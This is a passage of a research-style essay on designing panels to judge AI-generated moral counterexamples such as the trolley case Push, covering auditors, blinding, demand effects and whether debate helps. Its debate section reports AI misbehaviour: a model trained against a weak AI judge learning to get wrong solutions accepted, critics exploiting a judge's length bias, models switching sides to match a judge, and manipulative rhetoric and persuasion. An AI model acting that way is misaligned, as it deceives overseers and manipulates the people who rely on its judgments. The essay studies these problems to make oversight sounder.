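Trained moral philosophers also have theories to protect. An ethicist who has defended the numbers principle in print is unlikely to accept Push as a counterexample. Theory can also influence their verdicts in subtler ways. Kauppinen admits to being able to judge the six-option case only by reasoning from principles that simpler cases support. This is a sensible way to decide what to do, but as Kauppinen points out, a case can't test principles if we can only reach a verdict on it by inferring that verdict from principles. A judge without that training who has only a hunch about the case might give the panel more independent evidence.

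It would help to know how often professional ethicists agree, but sound evidence is hard to find. Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* mentions a 1993 study that purported to find no convergence in bioethicists' views on cases, but only as an example of questionable statistics. Even high agreement would be hard to interpret, because ethicists who learned the same cases from the same books could all make the same mistakes. Such correlated errors are a problem for any panel.

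### Auditors instead of voters

The evidence favours having ethicists audit cases and leaving the verdicts to other judges. They could start with the 59 cases that the illustrative panel accepted, of which 9 were sound. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 20 hours, compared with more than 330 for all 1,000 submissions. If the auditors found a real fault in 60% of the unsound cases and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ones, about 8 sound and 20 unsound cases would remain, raising the share of sound cases from 15% to 29%. The 60% and 10% rates are invented, and organisers should measure the real ones by mixing in cases whose faults they already know.

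Auditors shouldn't be able to reject a case on their judgment alone, since that would let their commitments influence the outcome again. A safer rule would require them to name the fault and write a version of the case without it. An auditor who thinks Push succeeds because of physical contact would submit Drop, and ordinary judges who hadn't seen Push would rate it. With a cutoff of 5, Drop's average of 4.5 would sustain the objection. If Drop had averaged 5.2, the refutation would stand, whatever the auditor thought of it.

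An auditor could abuse this rule by removing too much. Someone who wants to save the numbers principle might "repair" Push by having the hiker agree to be pushed, and the case would then fail as a counterexample for a reason unrelated to manipulation. Before the new version goes to the judges, a second auditor, preferably one who rejects the principle, should confirm that it changes only the feature named in the objection.

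## Should judges be kept from knowing what a case is for?

An ethicist who audits a case has to know which principle it attacks to check what that principle implies. The judges who vote don't need to know. They can say whether pushing the hiker was wrong, and the organisers can compare their answer with the numbers principle afterwards.

Blinding judges in this way takes little effort and probably helps most when they care about the principle, but it doesn't correct a slanted text. Nobody seems to have compared blinded and unblinded judges of moral counterexamples, though a small study could easily have gone unnoticed. Horne and colleagues' participants were effectively blinded because they judged Transplant before they saw the principle, but the study had no unblinded group for comparison. The evidence must therefore come from clinical trials, forensic laboratories and surveys on other subjects.

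### What to withhold

Organisers can withhold four things, each for a different reason:

| Withheld from the judge | Error this should prevent |
|---|---|
| The principle under test | Bending the verdict to save a principle the judge likes, or to sink one they dislike |
| The author of the case | Deferring to a source the judge respects, or dismissing one they distrust |
| The verdict the author wants | Going along with it to be helpful, or resisting it out of annoyance |
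| The other judges' votes | Copying the majority, so that ten votes carry less information than ten separate opinions |

The last is the easiest to justify, since judging Push doesn't require knowing how others voted. Forensic laboratories use a similar practice, blind verification, which *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* says prevents one examiner's conclusions from influencing another's. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that fingerprint examiners tended to abandon a match they had made themselves after hearing that an earlier evaluation had wrongly declared a match.

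To see why the principle matters, imagine a judge who has believed for years that the number of lives saved is what counts. An organiser could ask this judge about Push in two ways:

- Does this case refute the principle that you may kill one person whenever that is the only way to save five?
- Was it wrong to push the hiker?

The first question tells the judge what would follow from a "yes". A judge who favors the principle then has a motive to look for grounds to say "no", perhaps by doubting that a man with a backpack could stop a trolley. A judge who finds the principle silly has the opposite motive and may accept a weak case. The second question doesn't remove either motive, but it gives the judge much less information to act on.

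The first question also combines two tasks, working out what the principle implies and judging the act. A judge might answer "no" because they think pushing is fine, or because they think pushing wasn't the only way, since you could have shouted a warning. Organisers can't tell these answers apart. If organisers ask only about the act, someone else has to work out what the principle implies, preferably before seeing any votes.

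It's better to collect judges' reactions before telling them which principle a case is meant to test, because a verdict adjusted to fit a principle can't then test that principle. Kauppinen's verdict on the six-option case had the same problem. A respectable objection is that a judge who is very confident in the numbers principle may reasonably conclude that their first reaction to Push is mistaken, and philosophers often revise their verdicts in this way. But the reactions can still be weighed against the principle afterwards, where everyone can see how much weight the principle gets.

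### Blind judges still read the author's words

Strickland and Suben (2012), in *Experimenter Philosophy*, tested how experimenters' expectations affect the materials they write. They randomly gave undergraduates one of two opposing hypotheses about how people think of consciousness, then asked them to design an experiment. The students wrote sentences ascribing mental states to groups, some about states such as beliefs and others about feelings. Online participants rated how natural each sentence sounded, and the ratings tended to match what the sentence's author had been led to expect.

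To take an invented example, someone who expects people to reject the idea of a company with feelings might write "Acme is undergoing a pang of sorrow", while someone who expects them to accept it might write "Acme is upset about the lawsuit". Hiding the hypothesis from the raters would not have helped, because the bias would have reached them through the wording of the sentences.

The study was about minds rather than morals, and students wrote its cases, rather than an AI system searching for refutations. If anything, an AI generator should produce a stronger bias, because it also discards the cases that fail. Judges who know nothing about the numbers principle will still react to wording such as "you shove the terrified hiker to his death".

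A case's wording can also reveal the verdict that organisers are trying to hide. *A slugfest of intuitions*, which discusses thought experiments about language, warns that experimenters may disclose their own beliefs about the outcome without realising it. For example, ending a case by asking whether you would "really" push an innocent man makes the expected verdict obvious.

Organisers can hide a generator's purpose from the people who rewrite its cases, though not from the generator itself. For example, when they commission several framings of Push, they could tell the writers neither the principle nor the generator's intended verdict.

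### Doctors and fingerprint examiners

In a clinical trial, somebody has to decide how well each patient is doing. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors who knew which treatment patients had received with assessors in the same trials who didn't. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives their estimates for subjective outcomes, meaning those that require judgment:

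| Type of outcome | Unblinded compared with blinded assessors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Rating on a scale | Difference of −0.23 standard deviations | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

Ratios below 1 and differences below 0 mean that the treatment looked better to unblinded assessors than to blinded ones. For example, if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, a ratio of 0.64 means that unblinded assessors would have reported a cut of about 49%. According to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*, the unblinded assessors were too optimistic about patients who had received the treatment.

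On the seven-point trolley scale, 0.23 standard deviations is about 0.4 points. If judges who liked the numbers principle lowered their ratings by that much, the rating for Push would fall from 5.3 to 4.9, and the refutation would no longer count under a cutoff of 5.

Comparisons between different trials are less worrying. Researchers who pooled studies comparing trials with and without blinded assessors found a ratio of 1.01, or practically no difference, though they mixed subjective and objective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no difference for side effects, even subjective ones (ratio 1.01, interval 0.92 to 1.11).

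Comparisons within a trial deserve more weight than comparisons between trials, because blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trial judge the same treatment, while separate trials differ in many other ways that can hide a bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the within-trial evidence on yes-or-no outcomes as moderately certain and the between-trial evidence as less certain. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be ones where researchers already expected bias. The side-effects result suggests that knowing the treatment doesn't always affect assessments, perhaps because assessors are less invested in side effects than in a cure.

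Forensic examiners face a version of the same problem. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had judged before. When researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, since people also change their minds without prompting (14% of moral verdicts crossed the midpoint in the retest study described earlier). But a systematic review also found that confirmation bias had influenced examiners in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

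Itiel Dror, who led much of this research, recommends controlling the order in which examiners receive information. In his method, linear sequential unmasking, examiners study the evidence itself before they look at the suspect or a theory of what happened. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. Examiners then receive further information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items.

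Dror's *Biased and Biasing* connects this approach to the FBI's wrongful identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official investigation criticised the examiners for circular reasoning, because they had let Mayfield's clear prints influence what they saw in the blurred print from Spain. A judge who knows the principle can make a similar mistake with Push. Having decided that the principle must hold, they may start to read into the story that the hiker had time to jump clear.

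A panel uses a case to test a moral principle, so the judges should vote on the case before they learn which principle it tests. The experiments on context don't show how many errors this would prevent, because they measured the bias from context without testing whether withholding the principle reduces it.

Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate. In reply, *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites an analysis by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on less evidence, markedly raising the risk of convicting innocent people. A panel has the same weakness. As calculated in the first section, accepting twice as many unsound cases cuts the share of accepted cases that are real refutations from 15% to 8%.

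### Most survey respondents don't try to help

Psychologists have long worried about demand effects, which occur when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and adjust their answers to fit. In online surveys, the effects are often too small to detect.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents, including one on whether people prefer a news story from an outlet that favours their party. Telling some respondents the hypothesis beforehand made little difference to the results. Offering a bonus of $0.25 for supporting the hypothesis sometimes shifted responses towards it. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the bonus raised the effect in a study about attacking a foreign country by 14 percentage points. Among people from a commercial survey panel, it had no detectable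 effect.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately told participants what the researchers expected in 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. They concluded that typical demand effects are probably modest, with bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. An earlier version of the work, de Quidt and colleagues' 2017 working paper, shows how much the wording matters. When researchers said "you will do us a favor" by choosing more or less, the two groups ended up between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation apart. An organiser who invites judges to "help us find the flaws in this principle" is making that sort of request.

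The closest evidence on moral verdicts comes from Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*. They asked 752 people to imagine being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases for research that will probably save more animals later, and to decide whether to quit. Among people who read that the researchers expected more quitting, 58% said they would quit, compared with 53% of those who read the opposite and 55% of those who read neither prediction. Most people had taken in the message, since 85% of the first group thought the researchers expected people to quit, compared with only 32% of the second.

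Pooling this experiment with two others, Woodley and colleagues could rule out effects larger than d = 0.20. That limit is low enough for most psychology, but an effect of 0.20 could still change the result on a panel that uses a cutoff. On the trolley scale, it is about 0.34 points, just enough to lower Push from 5.3 to below 5. Their best estimate, d = 0.04, would lower Push only to about 5.2.

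Some studies find larger effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. A new study could plausibly find a shift anywhere from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. However, most of that work tested students in person. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that the potential impact is limited. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) imitated an ill-intentioned researcher by pushing participants in whichever direction would spoil the result, and found no evidence that this could eliminate or reverse it.

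The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays the objection that demand effects didn't appear because respondents weren't paying attention. Mummolo and Peterson found that many respondents couldn't pick out the hypothesis even after reading it. The 2017 working paper found some signs that attentive people responded more strongly, but Woodley and colleagues found none. Panel judges should be paying attention, so organisers can't rely on inattention to prevent demand effects.

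A bigger difference is that survey respondents rarely care whether the hypothesis is true. Woodley and colleagues cite an experiment whose participants did care. Habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games. An ethicist who has defended the numbers principle in print is more like those gamers than like someone earning a few dollars from a survey. So hiding the principle should matter a lot for committed judges and perhaps hardly at all for anonymous ones.

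A panel could test this by telling a random half of its judges which principle each case attacks. It would need nearly 400 judges in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20.

### When the judges guess

Blinding fails if judges can work out what they aren't supposed to know. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, 33% of people who had heard nothing about the hypothesis still picked it from a list of six or seven. Some of these were lucky guesses, and if everyone who didn't know picked at random, only about 20% had worked it out.

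Philosophers would do much better at guessing what Push is for, because they know the case and what it is supposed to show from the trolley literature. Moving the story to a mine or a hospital might disguise it, but would also change facts that could matter to the verdict.

Even a layperson will notice a pattern if all 20 cases in a session involve killing one person to save several. Organisers can mix in cases aimed at other principles and some aimed at none. This takes up judges' time and brings back the order effects that counterbalancing was meant to measure, so it's probably worth doing only when judges have a stake in the result.

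Panel designers should also ask judges at the end which principle they thought the case was meant to test. Comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right and wrong is unreliable, since good guessers may be more attentive or better read. Mummolo and Peterson reduced this problem by sorting people according to whether they had guessed the purpose of an *earlier* experiment. Among people who had received no information about that experiment, the effect in the next one was 6 percentage points larger for good guessers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

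### Can you warn judges without telling them?

Blinding judges to a case's purpose could also make them easier to manipulate if it keeps them from suspecting that the case is slanted. People often resist when they know someone is trying to persuade them, but the Hong Kong experiment suggested that persuasion by a chatbot can otherwise go unnoticed.

A warning can be useful without revealing the verdict. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), a modest absolute reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

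In the second of the two experiments, some people also learned which way the chatbot would argue. This reduced the shift by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two warnings, but there's no sign that judges need to know the direction.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling people a chatbot's purpose made it less persuasive. They thought of more counterarguments and found the conversation more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, while people told only that it was an AI did not. Organisers could therefore hide who wrote a case and still tell judges that its author may have wanted a particular verdict.

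Warnings don't always change behaviour, however. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises earlier research in which disclosure changed people's opinion of AI-generated content more readily than what they chose or shared. Timing may matter too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI steered shoppers towards sponsored books, and the researchers told them only after they had chosen. The share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. A panel should therefore warn its judges before they read the first case, but it can withhold the name of the principle until after the vote. A warning such as "some of these descriptions may be worded to push you towards a particular verdict" would be enough, provided every judge sees it before every batch.

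All of this evidence on warnings comes from chatbot conversations or other AI-generated content. A bare case contains less argument to resist, so a warning may help a panel less. A warning may also make judges suspicious of everything. Some of Orchinik and Rand's participants may simply have been reluctant to look gullible, and a judge who shared that worry would reject sound counterexamples along with manipulative ones.

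The illustrative panel accepts 9 of the 10 sound cases and 50 unsound ones. If a warning halved both numbers, real refutations would still make up 15% of the accepted cases, and the panel would miss about half of the sound ones. If the warning halved only the number of unsound cases accepted, that share would rise to just over a quarter. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade, so organisers should test their own warning on cases whose faults they already know.

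## Does a defender who answers each refutation improve the verdict?

A warning can make judges wary of slanted descriptions in general, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with the case they are reading. A defender might, because the defender is a person or AI system that argues for the principle and so has good reason to look for a fault in a case that seems to refute it.

Judges tend to decide questions of fact better after hearing two opposing advocates than after hearing only one. Nobody seems to have tested this on moral counterexamples, and a good defender could persuade a panel to reject a sound counterexample as well as an unsound one. Defenders are probably most useful when they raise objections that somebody else can check.

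### Five ways to answer Push

Suppose the judges have rated Push without knowing which principle it tests. The average is 5.3, above the cutoff of 5, so the case counts against the numbers principle. The organisers now reveal the principle and let the defender answer. The defender could do any of the following:

- Dispute the verdict. Pushing the hiker is permissible, because otherwise five people die instead of one, and judges who think about those five will come to agree.
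- Blame an irrelevant feature. The judges are reacting to the physical contact, which doesn't matter morally.
- Deny the implication. The principle applies only when killing is the only way to save the five, and nothing in the story rules out shouting a warning to them.
- Accept the result. People will go on condemning the push, but the principle has so much else in its favour that we should keep it anyway.
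- Amend the principle. You may kill one person to save five, unless you use that person's body to do it.

Suppose the defender blames the contact for Push's rating and submits Drop, which removes the contact, as evidence. New judges give Drop an average of 4.5. The generator can answer that 4.5 is still on the bad side of neutral, and that removing the contact closed only half of the gap between Push (5.3) and Switch (3.7). Both are right, and the panel now has to settle the narrower question of whether contact matters morally. If the judges say it doesn't, the verdict on Push is suspended, and the generator can look for a case without contact that reaches 5.

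When the defender denies the implication, the generator can usually repair the case quickly. It adds a sentence saying that the five can't hear you, and new judges rate the longer version. The refutation stands if the average rating stays above the cutoff.

Disputing the verdict and accepting the result are easy to confuse, because in both cases the defender says that you may push the hiker. A defender who disputes the verdict is trying to change the judges' votes. One who accepts the result has given up on that, so the refutation stands under the panel's rule, and the defender can only ask whoever uses the panel's findings to keep the principle despite it.

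By amending the principle, the defender also concedes that the case refuted the original version. The generator can then attack the new version, perhaps with Loop, where the trolley stops only because it hits and kills the man on the side track. Organisers should treat each amendment as a new principle and test it on the old cases too. Otherwise the defender could keep adding exceptions until no case could refute the principle, for example by allowing you to kill one to save five except when that would be wrong.

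| Reply | How to check it | What happens if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute the verdict | No independent check | The refutation fails |
| Blame an irrelevant feature | New judges rate a version without the feature | The verdict is suspended |
| Deny the implication | Someone compares the principle with the story | The case needs repair or drops out |
| Accept the result | Nothing to check | The refutation stands |
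| Amend the principle | Test the new version on old and new cases | The old principle is refuted |

A fluent defender can slide between these replies within a paragraph, so organisers should require it to name one and stick to it.

### Debate and consultancy

Most of the evidence on defenders comes from research on debate, in which two advocates argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope, as Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, is that exposing a falsehood is easier than keeping up a consistent deception. An opponent only has to find one part of a liar's story that doesn't fit the rest. For example, if a defender claimed that nobody objects to dropping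 the hiker, the generator could produce the ratings for Drop.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. In most experiments, the assigned answer is wrong about half the time. A panel can accidentally become a consultancy if the judges vote right after the defender answers Push, because they have then heard from only one advocate, whose job was to defend the principle. Someone therefore has to answer the defender before the judges vote.

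Results up to 2024 were mixed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that short debates in 2022 did not improve people's answers to hard reading questions. Debate later beat consultancy in experiments where only the debaters could read the passage, but the advantage weakened when the judge could read it too, according to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They add that Zachary Kenton's team found smaller gains in 2024 when it extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human judges made errors in consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

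The models in those experiments are weak by current standards, but the point about hidden evidence still applies. Judges on a moral panel can read all of Push, so a defender can't help by quoting text they can't see. It has to point out something they overlooked or add something new, such as the ratings for Drop.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman and colleagues' experiment suits a panel's needs better than most because they chose judges who already had strong views. They screened 650 people and kept 68, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They answered before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy. In both procedures, which had three rounds, the advocates cited sources and the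 judges could ask questions. After quality checks, 448 sessions of each procedure remained.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically non-significant 4.7 points for sceptical judges.

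Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The published percentages also imply that they corrected a wrong answer in about 15.5% of sessions under either procedure. Nearly all of debate's advantage for these judges therefore came from their abandoning fewer correct answers. It's less clear that debate helped them more than it helped sceptics, because that difference could easily have been due to chance in a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same people (p = 0.13).

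The consultancy results show how often an advocate can mislead a judge when no one argues back. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end of only 49% of those sessions.

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between how confident people are and whether they turn out to be right, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Someone who reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and clearly worse after a consultancy. This matters for any panel that gives more weight to confident judges.

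A panel without a defender reads the bare case and hears no advocate, so consultancy isn't really the alternative to a defender. The more relevant comparison is between judges' answers before and after the debate, which improved by about 7 points. No group just read the sources and answered again, so some of that gain may have come from the sources the debaters cited or from spending about 11 minutes on the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that human judges gained from debate and not from consultancy.

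### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, so a computer could check every answer. One model proposed a solution and defended it, while a critic assessed the solution and gave reasons. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer. In the other two, it made no difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

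The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Among the correct verdicts reviewed in one of the pairings where debate failed, the share in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge seems to have relied on the critic instead of doing its own checking.

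Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and human judges may not respond in the same way. But organisers could use the same test by giving the defender and the judges a batch of cases with planted faults, such as a rewrite that changes a fact, and seeing who finds more. If the defender does no better than the judges, they probably have little to learn from it.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One short exchange per case might therefore be enough for a panel with 59 refutations to review.

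Elasky and colleagues' critic, however, could agree with the proposer, whereas a defender normally has to oppose every refutation. Judges learn nothing from the objections of an advocate who objects to everything. Organisers should therefore let the defender concede, and tell the judges how often it does. If it has conceded 30 of the last 50 cases, judges can treat its objection in the next case as some evidence against the refutation.

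A generator that learns from the panel's decisions makes the defender's job harder. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this kind of pressure by training a model on mathematics problems and rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a real answer checker replaced the judge.

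In early runs, the critics learned to write increasingly long objections and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limiting critics to 150 words stopped this but left them less room to explain a subtle objection. A defender that learns from a moral panel could exploit its judges in the same way, so a word limit for both sides seems sensible.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether manipulative rhetoric still works when an opponent can answer it. They recruited 369 people online as judges. AI models wrote the debates and helped to screen them, but the reported verdicts are all from the human judges. Each judge read one debate about a detective story and chose between two sides, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect.

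In most of the debates, the researchers altered one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, without changing the evidence in the story. This shifted choices towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated shifts for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but no single technique had a statistically significant effect on its own.

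If 58% of a panel condemned pushing the hiker, a shift of that size would turn the majority into a minority. The researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. This selection makes their result more relevant to a panel facing a generator than most research on persuasion. But the study had no consultancy group and no group that read only the story. It shows that rhetoric can influence a debate, but it can't show whether judges would be easier or harder to mislead without one.

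Speaking order may matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. They therefore chose the first speaker about 60% of the time, whether or not that speaker was right.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because there were only four stories and the order within each story never changed. The true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the gap of 22 points could partly reflect how hard the stories were. Liu and colleagues could have ruled this out by running every story in both orders. (Their main result doesn't have this problem, since they altered each side in every story.)

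AI judges can have the opposite bias. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, with an AI model as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge usually favoured whoever spoke second. Organisers therefore can't assume that either speaking position is safe.

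A panel could have the generator and the defender write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then counterbalance the order in which judges read them. The order of replies can't be counterbalanced in the same way, because a reply makes no sense before the statement it answers. If most of the value lies in the opening statements, as Elasky and colleagues found, a panel could drop the replies and lose little. The defender's opening statement would still answer the case itself, which everyone has read.

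The 30% of Liu and colleagues' participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. Spotting the rhetoric may have protected them, or people who found a side unconvincing may just have been more likely to call it biased afterwards. Judges who explained their choice by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This is also only a correlation, but it fits the idea that debate works best when there is something to check, and Push contains no physical evidence.

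### Does the defender have to mean it?

Organisers will usually have to appoint someone to defend the principle, and that person may not believe it. Research on devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against a group's preferred view, suggests that the defender's sincerity matters.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All of them favoured a low amount. In some groups, a supposed fourth member argued for a high amount, and was presented either as sincere or as someone the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written the same arguments for both. People who faced the seemingly sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced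 the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether a devil's advocate works better if everybody knows she believes what she is saying. Groups discussed a management problem, again with a script for the dissenter, and then suggested as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one who openly held the view she had been told to argue. That advocate differed from the sincere dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

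Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they know they can't change that person's mind. If so, judges would engage less with AI defenders, since everyone knows their side was assigned. But Nemeth's experiments counted thoughts and solutions. They didn't measure whether people reached a correct verdict, and a judge can think of many considerations on both sides and still get Push wrong.

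Other experiments are more favourable to devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, summarise past work as showing that groups perform better with devil's advocacy than with expert-based approaches that involve no conflict. They report the same benefit for dialectical inquiry, where the critic also proposes an alternative. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still worse than a sincere opponent.

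Two studies of three-person groups compared real disagreement with the devil's advocate procedure. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers, in which groups whose members really disagreed searched for information less one-sidedly than groups that used a devil's advocate. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment in group decision making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate had a weaker tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. So an appointed defender may work best on a panel where some judges already like the principle. But these groups made practical decisions together, whereas a panel's judges may never speak to one another.

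A human defender who sincerely holds the principle is fairly easy to find. Some ethicists judge Push poorly because they are committed to the principle, but that commitment helps them defend it, as long as someone else does the judging.

Sincerity is harder to define for an AI defender. Carro and colleagues put 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, to four models from 2024 and 2025. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently across rewordings, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another in front of an AI judge, arguing both for and against their beliefs. All four were more persuasive when defending their own view.

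However, debaters who argued for their own views may have done better because the judge often already agreed with them. AI models learn from similar data, so the judge probably shared many of the debaters' beliefs. It picked the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each took. Another AI model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, and it rated the arguments that debaters made *against* their own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sincere arguments are better.

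Letting an AI defender choose its own side wouldn't guarantee sincerity. When Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge who disagreed with it and then let the model choose a side, it often switched to the judge's view. Organisers should at least not tell the defender anything about the judges' opinions.

### Nobody has the answer key

Researchers can say that debate made judges more accurate because the questions had answers that could be checked, such as whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, or who the culprit is in a detective story. Nobody can look up whether it is wrong to push the hiker, so if a defender persuades ten judges to change their minds, the organisers can't tell whether the defender has corrected ten mistakes or caused them.

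Debate is also less likely to expose a false moral principle than a false factual claim. An opponent can find evidence against a false claim about masks, but a false moral principle may conflict only with people's verdicts on cases, which the defender is trying to change. If the defender says that pushing the hiker is fine, no further fact refutes this, and the defender can stay consistent by giving the same answer about Drop and Transplant.

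In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had AI models discuss 1,000 everyday disputes, with no answer key, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models gave verdicts, read each other's reasons and could then change their verdicts. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in six disputes and Gemini in about 410. Stubbornness is a much more likely explanation than GPT-4.1 having the better reasons nearly every time. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became far more likely to follow whichever model had gone before it. The models are old, but a panel's agreement after a discussion may also depend on how the organisers arranged it.

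Even if moral debates worked as well as factual ones, adding a defender would improve the verdict only modestly. Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges kept about 87% of their correct first answers after a debate, and about 57% of their wrong ones. The illustrative panel accepted 9 sound cases and 50 unsound ones. If its decisions survived debate at those rates, about 8 sound cases and 28 unsound ones would remain, and the share of accepted cases that were sound would rise from 15% to 22%. This estimate crudely treats a panel's decision like one person's answer. A defender who was equally persuasive against sound and unsound cases would leave the share at 15% and cause the panel to reject more sound cases. That possibility is realistic, since about a third of people reversed their trolley verdicts after a single AI counterargument, whichever side they had started on.

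It is probably best to handle the defender's replies according to what they claim. If the defender denies an implication or blames an irrelevant feature, someone can check the claim, and the panel can act on the result. If the defender disputes the verdict, organisers could publish the argument but keep the judges' original votes as the official result. This would preserve some mistaken first reactions that a good argument would correct. For example, a judge might condemn the push without having taken in that five people will otherwise die. But organisers can catch that particular mistake with a factual question, without asking an advocate to persuade anyone.

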